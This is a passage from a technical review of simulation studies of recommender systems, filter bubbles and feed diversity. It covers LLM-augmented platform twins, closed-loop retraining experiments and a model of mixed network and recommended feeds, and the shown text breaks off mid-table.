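The Platform Twin recommends and promotes videos. For each user, it gathers about 100 candidates from followed creators, from videos close to the user's tastes, and from a viral pool of the fastest-rising 1 per cent. It ranks the candidates by similarity, quality, recency and social connections, then removes repeated creators.

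The platform promotes new videos in stages. It first shows each one to a small test audience, of about 100 impressions according to the main text and 200 to 500 according to the appendix. If more than 15 per cent of impressions lead to engagement, the video reaches a larger audience. If it then draws more than 100 interactions an hour, it enters the viral pool, and the platform can recommend it to anyone. This last threshold is a count, not a rate, so a video can pass it simply because the platform has shown it to more people. This makes the simulator well suited to studying the popularity loop.

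Formulas determine most of the users' behaviour in this simulator, so language models play a smaller role than its title, *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin*, might suggest. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, can write user profiles, captions and plans for creators, and can forecast trends.

### Three ways to manage trends

Zhang and colleagues compare three control strategies in the experiment that reports hashtag entropy. Under the baseline, the platform runs its ordinary recommender without intervening in trends. Under rule-based control, it boosts hashtags that are already rising fast, for instance those with more than 100 posts an hour. Under language-model control, GPT-4 receives recent activity for each hashtag and predicts which ones will soon rise fast, so the platform can boost them early. Fixed rules still determine whether the platform boosts a hashtag.

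The team ran each strategy with three spending limits for the language model ($10, $50 and $100) and three random seeds (the starting values for the simulator's random draws), for a total of 27 runs of 200 steps each. The table shows the mean and standard deviation for each strategy.

| | No control | Rule-based control | Language-model forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch time (seconds) | 9.656 ± 0.057 | 9.674 ± 0.079 | 9.785 ± 0.018 |
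| Skip rate | 0.363 ± 0.005 | 0.363 ± 0.004 | 0.361 ± 0.001 |
| View-Gini | 0.886 ± 0.023 | 0.893 ± 0.023 | 0.964 ± 0.003 |
| Hashtag entropy (bits) | 4.469 ± 0.034 | 4.469 ± 0.034 | 4.469 ± 0.034 |

Rule-based control made almost no difference. With forecasting, watch time was 1.3 per cent higher than without control, and views were much more concentrated. The Gini would be 0.886 if 11.4 per cent of items shared all the views equally, and 0.964 if 3.6 per cent did.

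Zhang and colleagues conclude that forecasting raised engagement without narrowing "the platform's topical breadth". They call the result a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses, and say that it avoids the filter bubble often associated with aggressive optimisation. They acknowledge the rise in concentration as a trade-off. But the result is unlikely to be a Pareto improvement if creators are counted, because overall viewing barely changed and most of it went to a much smaller share of items, so many other items must have lost views.

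Concentration can rise without any loss of topical breadth. In the app with 16 videos, if one video on each topic took all of that topic's views, the Gini would rise from 0 to 0.75 while pooled entropy stayed at 2 bits. Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar effect, in which the language model directed viewers to better videos within existing topics. The simulator gives every video a quality score, so they could test this directly by checking whether the average quality of the videos viewed is higher with forecasting.

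Alternatively, early boosts may create hits regardless of quality. A boosted hashtag gives its videos more impressions, which help them reach 100 interactions an hour and enter the viral pool. The forecast then looks accurate partly because the platform acted on it. To separate the value of good forecasts from the effect of boosting, the team would need a fourth strategy that boosts the same number of hashtags at random.

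### Which hashtags the entropy describes

The entropy figures are too similar to be a plausible result of three different ranking strategies. All three strategies have the same mean and standard deviation to three decimal places, although mean watch time and view-Gini differ across all three.

Zhang and colleagues leave unclear whether the entropy describes views. If it does, the increase in concentration alone should have changed it. Suppose each video has one of 22 equally common hashtags, which gives an entropy of 4.46 bits, close to the reported figure. In a catalogue of 1,000 videos, a Gini of 0.886 corresponds to 114 videos sharing the views equally, and a Gini of 0.964 to 36. Even if the platform chose those videos without regard to topic, a set of 36 would represent the 22 hashtags less evenly than a set of 114, and the expected entropy would fall by about 0.3 bits. With 10,000 videos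 it would fall by about 0.03 bits, still visible at three decimal places.

The entropy figures match across strategies, as they would if they were calculated from posted videos. With the same seeds, the simulator could generate the same posts under every strategy, so hashtag entropy would be the same whatever the platform showed people. This is an inference, and a reporting error could also explain the match. If the inference is correct, the stable entropy is evidence only that the supply of hashtags did not change, and the simulated creators did not respond to the boosts by adopting the favoured hashtags, as real creators might.

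Even if the 4.469 bits did describe views, the average individual entropy could, by the identity, be anywhere from 0 to 4.469 bits. At 0 bits, every user would see a single hashtag, and there would be about 22 separate audiences. At 4.469 bits, every user would see the platform's full mixture. At 2 bits, the average user would see four effective hashtags, and there would be 5.5 separate audiences. Forecasting could move the platform between these states without changing the pooled figure.

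Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues concerns the supply of posts more directly. GPT-4 wrote three-day plans for some creators, suggesting themes, captions and hashtags, while the others used a fixed template. Across 48 runs of 350 steps, watch time was about 9.7 seconds with either kind of plan. The view-Gini was 0.953 with the template and 0.942 with GPT-4, a difference within the usual variation between runs. With GPT-4, income from viewers' gifts was 3.6 per cent higher and more evenly distributed. The GPT-4 averages include runs in which none of the creators adopted its plans, so they probably understate any effect.

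The team concludes that the platform's recommendations and promotion affect exposure more than creators' planning does. The results do not include hashtag entropy, though the entropy of posts would have been most useful here. A prompt in the appendix gives GPT-4 the top three trending hashtags and tells it to choose one for the creator. If every creator followed such advice, their posts could converge on a few hashtags without any change in the ranking.

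### What would reveal a bubble

To detect a bubble, Zhang and colleagues would need to know which hashtags each user was shown. The simulator already logs every impression with its user and video, so they may be able to get this from existing runs. They would take the same number of impressions from each user, calculate entropy for each user and for all users pooled, and compare strategies using the same seeds. In *SimTok*, Sukiennik, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate entropy separately for each of 20 simulated users, but only for the videos those users watched.

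Four possible results of such a comparison, with invented figures in bits, show what it could reveal.

| | Pooled exposure | Average individual exposure | Information from knowing the user | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.2 | Starting point |
| Forecasting, result A | 4.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 | Feeds narrow in different directions |
| Forecasting, result B | 3.4 | 3.0 | 0.4 | Feeds become more alike but stay as broad |
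| Forecasting, result C | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0.4 | Feeds become both narrower and more alike |
| Forecasting, result D | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.2 | No average change |

The entropy of posted hashtags could be 4.469 bits in all four results. The view-Gini could also rise to 0.964 in any of them, since hits can emerge within a niche or across the whole platform.

*Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, recommends comparing the topic entropy of the available content with that of each user's exposure, and treats a user entropy far below the supply entropy as a sign of isolation. This is better than using either figure alone, but it does not show whether the platform favours the same few topics for everybody or gives different topics to different people. Calculating the entropy of all users' exposure pooled together separates the two. The difference between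 supply and pooled entropy reflects the platform's overall preference for certain topics, and the difference between pooled and individual entropy reflects how much users' feeds diverge.

The comparison also needs a suitable baseline. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the platform personalises feeds even when it is not controlling trends, so comparing that condition with forecasting would measure the extra effect of boosting predicted hashtags. To find out whether the recommender itself creates bubbles, the team would also have to run the same users and videos with a random or chronological feed.

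### Seeds, settings and calibration

The 27 runs provide less evidence than 27 independent runs would, because the three spending limits of $10, $50 and $100 were nearly the same condition. The simulator starts replacing language-model output with cheaper substitutes only when spending reaches 80 per cent of the limit. Average spending on the language model was below $3 a run, and spending peaked at 28.7 per cent of the $10 limit. If the runs under each limit used the same seeds, the nine runs of each strategy amount to little more than three.

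Other results in the same paper suggest how much the figures can vary. In a separate 200-step test with three seeds, users with template profiles watched for an average of 9.75 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.11. That is about 0.09 seconds more than the 9.656 seconds without control, or nearly three-quarters of the 0.129-second gain that the team attributes to forecasting. The two tests may have used different settings, which adds to the doubt about the gain.

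The rise in view-Gini is better supported than the gain in watch time because it was larger relative to the variation between runs. But the Gini's level depends heavily on the set-up. It was 0.953 with template plans in the creator experiment and 0.886 without control in the trend experiment. That gap is almost as big as the one between no control and forecasting. The creator experiment ran for 350 steps instead of 200, which may have given the popularity loop more time to concentrate views.

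When GPT-4 rather than a template generated the users' profiles, average watch time fell from 9.75 to 8.14 seconds, a drop more than 12 times as large as the gain from forecasting. Zhang and colleagues present this as a check that the simulator responds sensibly to changes in its users. It also means the results depend on which profiles are realistic. The test did not include view-Gini or hashtag entropy, so it does not show whether forecasting would concentrate views as much among users with GPT-4 profiles.

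Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) focus mainly on such sensitivity in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. They had language models play a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Changing the format of a player's profile, but not the content, changed one model's cooperation rate by 76 percentage points and another's by only 1. They ran each condition with 30 seeds, ten times as many as Zhang and colleagues used. In a simulated social network, changing who was connected to whom or which users held the best-connected positions also changed how polarised the users became.

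Ye and colleagues argue that claims about policy need the strictest checks, because readers may take simulated effects for predictions about real platforms. Their own results come mostly from agents driven by a language model, while formulas control most of Zhang and colleagues' users, so the size of the effect does not carry over. Zhang and colleagues could still apply the remedy by repeating the three strategies with both kinds of profile, several promotion thresholds and the simulator's alternative recommenders, to see whether the rise in view-Gini still appears.

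The simulator's 12 video types also limit what it can show about topical breadth. An entropy of 4.469 bits is equivalent to about 22 equally common hashtags, or fewer than two per type. On a real platform, a feed can narrow from sport to chess and then to a single chess opening. With so few labels, the simulator can show little of that narrowing, even if its ranking encourages it.

The team also has not calibrated the simulator to records from a real platform. They acknowledge that matching long-term behaviour would require adjusting how profiles affect users and checking the totals against platform logs. They point out that the simulated creators' earnings are realistically unequal, with a small fraction earning most of the money. But they built in some inequality by using a power law to assign creators to tiers, so that a few would post most of the videos and attract most of the attention.

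Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, found similar weaknesses across the field. Many of the studies they reviewed relied only on people's judgement that the simulated behaviour was believable. Even the most rigorous did not adequately show that their models were accurate enough for their purpose. They also pointed out that different mechanisms can produce the same large-scale pattern. A realistic distribution of earnings is therefore weak evidence that the simulator would respond realistically to a new policy.

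The simulator may not be able to produce filter bubbles. By default, all users start with the same value, 0.1, in each of their 50 taste numbers, so differences in taste have to develop during the run. According to the appendix, when a user likes a dance video, the simulator moves the user's numbers towards a summary of the video in which certain positions stand for its type. But to decide how well the next video matches the user's tastes, it compares those numbers with part of a different list, made of random numbers generated from the video's keywords, in which no position stands for dance. The recommender might therefore show more dance videos to a user who had learned to like dance, but the user would watch them for longer only by chance.

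The main text describes a more direct comparison between the user's numbers and the video's summary, so the code may behave differently from the appendix's description. The team could settle the matter by ranking videos only by similarity to each user's past likes, switching off the viral pool, and checking whether individual entropy falls. If it stayed the same, the simulator could not be used to rule out filter bubbles under any other strategy.

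## Closed-loop simulations: what happens when recommenders retrain on their own effects

A closed-loop simulation follows a recommender through repeated rounds of retraining on choices that its own recommendations have influenced. Researchers simulate the loop because they can seldom study it on live platforms. Companies hold the data, few outsiders can observe users for years, and nobody can rerun the same period with the recommender switched off. A simulation makes such comparisons possible. It also records the posts that a platform could have shown but didn't, which Morini and colleagues point out are usually invisible to outsiders. But researchers have to decide how simulated users choose, and that decision can affect the results more than the recommender does.

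### What retraining adds

In each round of a closed-loop simulation, the recommender ranks items for each user and shows the top few. Each simulated user chooses something, the simulator logs the choice, and the recommender retrains on the longer log. *T-RECS* (2021) introduces software for building such simulations. The software keeps users' actual tastes separate from the recommender's estimates of them, so a researcher can see how far the two diverge.

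Many later simulations build on *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017), which simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. When a recommender was trained only once, similar users' choices temporarily became slightly more alike. With repeated retraining, their choices kept converging past the point that suited the users best, without a matching gain in how much they liked what they chose.

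This is direct evidence that retraining matters, but the comparison is confounded. A recommender that trained once could only recommend items that existed when it trained, and users never chose the same item twice. Its influence was therefore bound to fade as users worked through its best suggestions.

The finding also depended on how users were paired for comparison, which was set by one line of code. To measure convergence, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one who had the most similar profile in the recommender's own model, then measured how far their choices overlapped. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, replicated the study but at first paired users by their true tastes. With those pairs, two of the recommenders made users less alike than ideal recommendations would have, which reversed the conclusion.

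Pairing users by similarity favours one side of the comparison. Users with similar profiles in a recommender's model get similar lists from that recommender, while users with similar true tastes get similar lists from the ideal recommender. Random pairs avoid this problem, and with them Chaney and colleagues still found that every recommender except the one that recommends at random made users more alike than the ideal recommender did.

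*T-RECS* surveyed 15 simulation studies and found that the five about filter bubbles each defined the term differently. Winecoff and colleagues note that, in the model by Aridor and colleagues, recommendations keep one person's choices from becoming uniform but make different people's choices more alike.

### The diversity paradox

Other studies have similarly found that recommendations broaden what each person consumes while narrowing what everyone consumes in total. Researchers call this the diversity paradox, though both effects can occur together if everyone adds the same few products.

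Barlacchi and colleagues looked for the paradox using purchase records from Amazon and listening records from the music site Last.fm. After filtering, the Amazon data covered 1,021 shoppers and 1,448 items, which appear to be types of product (such as coffee) rather than individual products. The Last.fm data covered 366 listeners and 9,254 artists. The team tested eight recommenders, including a simple one that suggests items similar to past purchases and several neural networks. They ran each simulation five times, with each run covering two years and retraining the recommender every month.

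On each simulated day, users make as many choices as they actually made on that date. Each choice comes from the recommender's top 20 items with a probability called the adoption rate. Otherwise, the user chooses from a personal list of 40 per cent popular items, 40 per cent items from their own past and 20 per cent unfamiliar items. The team compared adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

Neither dataset showed both halves of the paradox strongly. On Last.fm, higher adoption made each listener's plays much more even across artists by the end of the two years, but the collective Gini changed little. On Amazon, individual purchases became only slightly more even, and under some recommenders they were less even at intermediate adoption rates. The collective Gini generally rose. Under SpectralCF, it went from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption, which is equivalent to going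 from 29 per cent of items sharing all purchases equally to 5 per cent. In one example, raising adoption from 0.2 to 0.8 increased purchases of coffee by 36 per cent and reduced purchases of electrical outlets by 86 per cent.

Not all of the individual gain on Last.fm reflects exploration, because the individual Gini covers only artists a listener has already played. When the team compared SpectralCF with ItemKNN, a simple similarity-based recommender, only ItemKNN clearly brought new listeners to niche artists. Under SpectralCF, artists kept almost the same audiences as before.

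The concentration seen on Amazon may be due more to the choice of recommender than to the feedback loop. SpectralCF, DCN-V2 and BPR raised the collective Gini most steeply. In an accuracy test before the simulation began, these three recommended only about 2, 4 and 7 per cent of the items, while each of the other five recommended at least 39 per cent. If shoppers chose evenly among only the 25 or so items that SpectralCF recommended, the Gini would be 0.98 even without any retraining. To measure what retraining adds, the team would need to run the same recommenders without retraining them after the first time.

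### Does the recommender cause the decline over time?

At any fixed adoption rate, individual consumption in these simulations became less even over the two years. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the loop gradually narrows what people consume, and that the individual gains from higher adoption are illusory. But they report the decline for all adoption rates, including zero, where users never follow a recommendation, so the recommender alone cannot explain it.

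The rule for users' own choices is a likely cause. It draws 40 per cent of their options from items they have already consumed, and gives popular items more weight for users whose past consumption is more uneven. Uneven consumption therefore becomes more uneven, with or without a recommender.

The individual Gini may also rise because histories get longer. Suppose a shopper's tastes never change, and half her purchases are coffee while the rest are spread evenly over ten other products. After two purchases, one of coffee and one of something else, her Gini is 0. After ten, with five of coffee and one each of five other products, it is 0.33. In the long run it settles at about 0.41. Barlacchi and colleagues define the individual Gini over a user's consumption history, so if their monthly figures are cumulative, some of the increase comes from longer histories.

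Comparing adoption rates gives better evidence about the recommender, because it holds the dates, the users and the number of choices constant. In that comparison, more recommendations generally meant more even individual consumption, especially on Last.fm. The simulation therefore supports the claim that some recommenders concentrate purchases across a whole shop, but not the claim that they narrow each shopper's consumption.

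### Users who have to choose

Yang and colleagues used a language model to simulate users' choices. Their simulator, RecLoop, has 4,905 users shopping for office products and 19,412 shopping for toys, with profiles based on real Amazon histories. In each of 15 cycles, the recommender shows every user five items, the language model picks one, and the recommender retrains. Every five cycles, the language model updates each user's profile to reflect the choices so far.

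The team compared two conventional recommenders, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, which score each item in the catalogue, with two generative ones, TIGER and OneRec. A generative recommender represents each item as a short sequence of codes, ordered from coarse to fine, and recommends an item by generating its codes one at a time.

The table shows how similar users' lists were by the last cycle and how concentrated exposure to toys became. Overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of items on both users' lists divided by the number on either. With five items per list, an overlap of 0.223 means two users shared roughly 1.8 items, and 0.064 means they shared about 0.6.

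| Recommender | Final overlap, office products | Final overlap, toys | Gini for toys, first cycle | Gini for toys, last cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec (conventional) | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 | 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec (conventional) | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 | 0.760 |
| TIGER (generative) | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 | 0.970 |
| OneRec (generative) | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 | 0.916 |

The entropy of the categories shown to each user fell in most cases, with the steepest early drops under the conventional recommenders. The exception was OneRec on the most fine-grained toy categories, where entropy stayed about 50 per cent above its starting level.

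Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to cocoons. Their results for office products support this, but those for toys are mixed. For toys, OneRec ended with the most overlap of the four recommenders, although its small difference from SASRec could be chance because the team ran each setting only once. Both generative recommenders also concentrated exposure on fewer toys than either conventional one from the first cycle. For office products, exposure ended up extremely concentrated under all four recommenders, with final Ginis of 0.966 to 0.993. These are equivalent to between 82 and 17 of the 2,420 items sharing all the exposure equally.

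The codes also show where a generative recommender narrows. Under TIGER, the entropy of the coarsest codes for office products fell by 54 per cent, while that of the finest codes fell by only 13 per cent. TIGER stopped recommending items from whole regions of the catalogue but still varied its recommendations within the rest. By the last cycle, 87 per cent of its recommendations started with one of just ten codes, up from 27 per cent. Larger models narrowed less. On toys, a version of OneRec with 3 billion parameters still used 129 of the coarsest codes at the end, compared with 63 for a version with half a billion.

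RecLoop's simulated users cannot refuse a recommendation. Even if all five items are unsuitable, the language model has to pick one, and the recommender learns from that choice as if the user had wanted the item. These forced choices soon outnumber the real ones in the training data. By the end, each user has made 15 simulated choices, compared with an average of about 11 real ones for office products and nine for toys.

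RecLoop also has no random or popularity-based feed as a baseline, so it can only compare the four personalised recommenders with one another.

### Users who can get bored

Sukiennik and colleagues used a language model to simulate 20 users of a short-video app. In each round, every user saw text descriptions of five videos from a stock of over 4,000 real ones. Users could watch, like, comment on or save each video, or reject it by skipping or disliking it, and the recommender retrained on their reactions.

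Entropy dropped sharply in the first few rounds. It later partly recovered among users the team described by their reason for using the app, such as entertainment or finding information, but not among users described by personality scores. In the first group, satisfaction fell and rose with diversity, which the team attributes to boredom with repetitive videos.

The recommender could break the loop by learning from users' boredom, but by default skips had zero weight in training. In another experiment, the team made skips count against similar videos, doubled the penalty for dislikes and gave comments and saves more weight. Entropy rose substantially and satisfaction stayed high. Because the team changed all these weights at once, the result doesn't show whether skips were responsible.

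The team also counted users as being in a filter bubble if they had seen fewer categories than the median user. This test can't detect narrowing that affects everyone, because if all users lost half their categories, the same users would still be below the median.

### Hits without tastes

A feedback loop can create hits even if users have no preferences. Morini and colleagues simulated 1,000 users of a social network over 60 days. The users posted, commented and reacted with fixed probabilities, and they chose which posts to interact with at random from a feed of ten. Most of the feeds had no model to retrain, but reactions could affect later rankings, which closed the loop. The table gives averages over ten runs on a network in which a few users have very many connections.

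| Feed | Gini across posts | Gini across creators | Share of eligible posts shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 0.68 | 0.26 | 38% |
| Most reactions first | 0.99 | 0.73 | 2% |
| Liked by similar users | 0.19 | 0.24 | almost 100% |
| Followed accounts favoured, newest first | 0.57 | 0.33 | 93% |
| Followed accounts favoured, most reactions first | 0.84 | 0.72 | 74% |
| Weighted mixture of signals | 0.46 | 0.42 | 98% |

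Ranking by reactions left about half the creators with no exposure. The number of reactions a post received in its first ten hours had a rank correlation of 0.98 with its later exposure. The reactions were random, so the differences in exposure did not reflect quality.

When the feed ranked posts by reactions, favouring followed accounts barely changed inequality among creators, but it shifted the extra exposure to those who already had many connections. On a network without such highly connected users, the Gini coefficient across creators under this feed was only 0.43.

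The weighted mixture combined recency, follows, past interactions and shared interests. It spread exposure more evenly across posts, but less evenly across creators, than the newest-first feed that favoured followed accounts.

The result for the recommender that shows posts liked by similar users is the least likely to carry over to real platforms. When reactions are random, no post has lasting appeal, so similar users don't converge on the same popular posts. Morini and colleagues warn that this type of recommender has amplified popularity in studies that used real interaction records.

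### Assumptions behind the results

The five simulations differ in how users choose, how they respond to repetition and what the researchers compare the recommender with.

| Simulation | How users choose | Effect of repetition | Comparison | Real data used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | By taste and position in the list | Users never choose an item twice | Ideal and random recommendations | None |
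| Barlacchi and colleagues | From the recommender's list or their own | Past choices become more likely | No adoption | Purchase and listening histories |
| Yang and colleagues | A language model must pick one of five | Left to the language model | Other recommenders only | Purchase histories |
| Sukiennik and colleagues | A language model reacts to each video | Left to the language model, which can skip | Other settings only | Videos, but not users |
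| Morini and colleagues | At random | None | Newest-first feeds | Hours when users are active |

How a simulation handles repeat choices also limits which measures make sense. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, users choose each item at most once, so their individual Gini would always be 0, however narrow their choices. In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation, users keep returning to old favourites, which raises the individual Gini. Neither result would show whether people tire of a topic, which determines whether a feed about chess eventually broadens again.

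### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

A simulation can be useful without realistic users. Winecoff and colleagues contrast Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods with a physical model of San Francisco Bay, which engineers calibrated with measurements before using it to assess a proposed dam. Schelling's model was unrealistic, but it showed that a simple preference about neighbours was enough to produce segregation. Morini and colleagues' use of random reactions similarly shows that ranking alone can create hits. Simulations that use language models to imitate real shoppers or viewers are more like the bay model and need similar calibration.

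Few simulations have been checked against real users. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calibrate their simulated users against real behaviour, and say that their figures do not estimate how severe cocoons are in practice. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) notes that researchers have rarely compared simulated and human users directly in interactive settings. According to *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey of recommenders built on language-model agents, a faithful simulator should match both the distributions in real data and users' causal responses. The responses matter especially in a closed loop, because an error in simulating how users react to one list affects the data used to produce the next.

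Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, found such an error in two language-model simulators. They raised users' activity setting from low to high without changing their tastes. The users should have browsed for longer but liked the same things, yet they accepted items further from their tastes. In one simulator, average satisfaction with film recommendations rose from 3.18 to 7.44, and from 3.06 to 6.51 even when nine in ten films were poor matches.

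Unlike the simulated users, the more active real users in the film-rating data behind the simulation gave lower ratings on average, with a rank correlation of −0.37. The correlation was much weaker for CDs, at −0.07. If a recommender retrains on simulated heavy users, they could therefore approve items that real heavy users would reject, which would make users seem more adventurous than they are. The bubble-escape test by Feng and colleagues may have this problem, since it set explorers' activity to the highest level. Kim and colleagues reduced the error by telling the language model how well each page of recommendations matched the user's usual categories before it decided whether to continue.

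Koley and Digrajkar (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms*, calibrated their simulator with data from the social network Mastodon and reproduced structural features of another network, Bluesky, with errors of 4 to 6 per cent. This shows that the simulated connections resemble real ones, but not that simulated users would react to a new recommender as real users do. A more demanding check would be to simulate a randomised experiment that a shopping site has already run, and see whether the diversity of shoppers' choices changes by as much in the simulation as it did in the experiment.

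## Feeds that mix followed accounts with recommendations

On most social networks, a feed combines posts from accounts the user follows with posts the platform recommends. The baseline for judging the recommendations is a feed of followed accounts alone, which is already selective because people tend to connect with others like themselves. *Out-of-Network Attention Dynamics on Bluesky* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should measure the effect of the follow network before attributing any narrowing of the feed to recommendations.

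In a paper from July 2026, Wang and Chang model a feed in which a share r of posts follows the platform's estimate of the user's preferences and the rest comes through the network. If uᵢ is topic i's share of the estimated preferences and nᵢ its share of the posts that arrive through the network, its share of the feed is

hᵢ = r uᵢ + (1 − r) nᵢ

In each round, a user sees a set number of posts from this mixture and retweets a few of them. Her retweets reach her followers, changing their network posts in the next round. The platform also uses her retweets to update its estimate of her preferences.

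### Why a little recommendation can broaden a feed

The entropy of the feed is S = −Σ hᵢ ln hᵢ. As r rises, it changes at the rate

dS/dr = Σ uᵢ(−ln hᵢ) − Σ nᵢ(−ln hᵢ)

The term −ln hᵢ is the surprise of topic i in the current feed, and it is larger for rarer topics. The first sum is the average surprise of a recommended post, and the second is the average surprise of a network post. Increasing the share of recommended posts broadens the feed as long as they are, on average, about rarer topics than the network posts they replace.

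This advantage shrinks as r rises, because the recommended topics become more common in the feed. The second derivative shows the same thing:

d²S/dr² = −Σ (uᵢ − nᵢ)²/hᵢ

It is never positive, so the entropy curve is concave. It can rise and then fall, but it can't fall and then rise.

Suppose the accounts a user follows post about politics 80 per cent of the time and cooking 20 per cent of the time, while the platform estimates her preferences at 10 per cent politics and 90 per cent cooking.

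| Share recommended (r) | Politics | Cooking | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

The first recommendations add the cooking posts that her network lacks. Beyond r = 0.43 they displace political posts, and beyond r = 0.86 her feed is narrower than it would be without recommendations.

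With two topics, entropy peaks between the extremes only if the network and the preferences lean towards different topics. If the platform instead put her preferences at 90 per cent politics, each added recommendation would narrow the feed, taking entropy from 0.72 bits down to 0.47, whereas an estimate of 60 per cent would raise it steadily to 0.97. Entropy can also peak without later falling below its starting level. With preferences of 30 per cent politics and 70 per cent cooking, it peaks at r = 0.6 and ends at 0.88 bits, still above the initial 0.72.

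Recommendations cannot broaden a feed if the network already supplies all topics equally. Wang and Chang assume this equal supply in their formula for entropy without recommendations, so any gain in their simulations must come from unevenness that the formula leaves out.

### The simulated network

The concavity argument assumes that the network's topics and the user's preferences are fixed. In the full model, both depend on earlier retweets, which in turn depend on r. Wang and Chang therefore simulated 18,076 users and 694 members of the US Congress, using real congressional tweets from 2014 to 2018 on 21 topics. On average, each user followed about 35 of the politicians and had links to about 180 other users, all chosen at random. Each user saw ten posts in each of 100 rounds and retweeted one post in a hundred, or about ten in total.

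| Share recommended (r) | Average normalised entropy | Effective number of topics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 5.7 |
| 0.12 | 0.61 | 6.4 |
| 0.35 | 0.57 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 3.0 |

The peak is higher than it looks because ten retweets can't cover 21 topics. Even users whose feeds covered all the topics equally would average only about 0.67.

Inequality of entropy between users was lowest when the recommended share of the feed, r, was 0.10, and it returned to its starting level at 0.27. When users retweeted more, the feed could include more recommendations before average entropy fell below its starting level. That limit rose from 0.35 at about ten retweets per user to 0.52 at about 50, while the limit for inequality stayed near 0.35. Wang and Chang suggest that platforms aim for a share of 0.15 to 0.20, which would improve diversity without making it more unequal.

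The simulated users have no tastes, because they retweet every topic at the same rate. The model records what a user happens to retweet as her preference, and the platform then shows her more of the same. Each time she retweets a post, the platform's estimate of her preference moves a fifth of the way towards that post's topic. At r = 1, the chance that two posts drawn from her feed are on different topics falls by an average of 4 per cent with each retweet (0.2² = 0.04), reaching about a sixth of its starting value after 43 retweets. The feed therefore narrows because the platform treats chance retweets as evidence of taste. Real users with broad, steady interests would counteract this to some extent.

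The gain at low r may also come partly from the set-up. When fitting the model to data, Wang and Chang start each user's estimated preferences at random values. If they did the same in this simulation, those values would make up on average about 45 per cent of a user's estimated preferences over her first ten retweets. Random preferences can easily include topics that Congress seldom tweets about. Repeating the simulation with starting preferences based on users' real earlier retweets would show whether the gain remains.

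The result also depends on the network being random. Wang and Chang acknowledge that real users may follow accounts by topic, which would shift the best value of r. If a keen cook follows mostly other cooks, the accounts she follows already match her preferences, so recommendations based on those preferences would add little variety.

### Comparisons outside the model

A change at Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, allows a rough comparison of the model's two extremes. In 2012 Zhihu stopped recommending content on the topics users had subscribed to and began recommending content based on the activity of their contacts. According to HKUST's (2024) summary of a study by Jia Liu and Ziwei Cong, users' topical interests became less concentrated, and popular topics gained significantly fewer subscribers than unpopular ones. Cong explains in McDonough School of Business' *The Edge* that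 the new system showed general users more of what their followers read, and that those followers tended to have stronger niche interests. The switch also increased new social ties by about 15 per cent and reduced subscriptions to questions by about 20 per cent.

This fits the simulation result that a feed based only on the network is broader than one based only on preferences. It does not test whether a mixed feed is broader than either, though Zhihu later adopted one.

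*Characterizing Information Diets of Social Media Users* (2017) comes closer to testing a mixture. It found that most Twitter users consumed information mainly on one or two topics, and that social recommendations added some variety. But it contrasted social recommendations with those focused on a user's own interests, the kind in Wang and Chang's model.

Iannelli, De Marzo and Castellano (2022), in *Filter Bubble effect in the multistate voter model*, simulated people who usually copied a peer's opinion but sometimes consulted a source that suggested the opinion they had held most often in the past. Above a certain probability of consulting that source, the population stayed polarised instead of reaching agreement. This threshold fell as the population grew, approaching zero in very large populations. The result is compatible with Wang and Chang's model, which concerns the range of topics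 each person shares rather than agreement between people. A modest amount of personalisation could broaden everyone's topics and still prevent agreement.

### Retweets of Congress from 2014 to 2018

Wang and Chang tested whether real behaviour fits the model using a dataset from *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* (Chang, Druckman and colleagues, 2025). It contains tweets by members of Congress and other users' retweets of them. Wang and Chang kept the 18,076 users who were active in every year from 2014 to 2018, who made about 2.3 million retweets in total. A classifier sorted the tweets into 20 policy topics, such as health and defence, and a 21st category for everything else.

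| Year | Average retweet entropy (nats) | Effective number of topics | Gini of entropy across users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.839 | 2.3 | 0.503 |
| 2017 | 1.310 | 3.7 | 0.321 |
| 2018 | 1.309 | 3.7 | 0.356 |

Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016. Wang and Chang write that both diversity and inequality between users rose after that year. In their figures, though, inequality fell by more than a third between 2014 and 2017 and then rose by only about a fifth of that amount.

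### How much of the rise comes from retweeting more

The average user's retweets rose from 13 in 2014 to 43 in 2018, which would by itself have raised measured entropy. Entropy measured from N retweets across K topics falls short of the true value by about (K − 1)/(2N) nats, or 0.77 for 13 retweets and 0.23 for 43. The difference of 0.54 nats is more than the observed rise of 0.47, but the formula is unreliable when a user has fewer retweets than there are topics.

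Calculating the scores directly for a hypothetical user avoids this problem. Every year, 75 per cent of her retweets come from one topic and the rest are split equally among the other 20. The table compares her expected scores with the real averages, in nats.

| | 13 retweets | 43 retweets | Rise |
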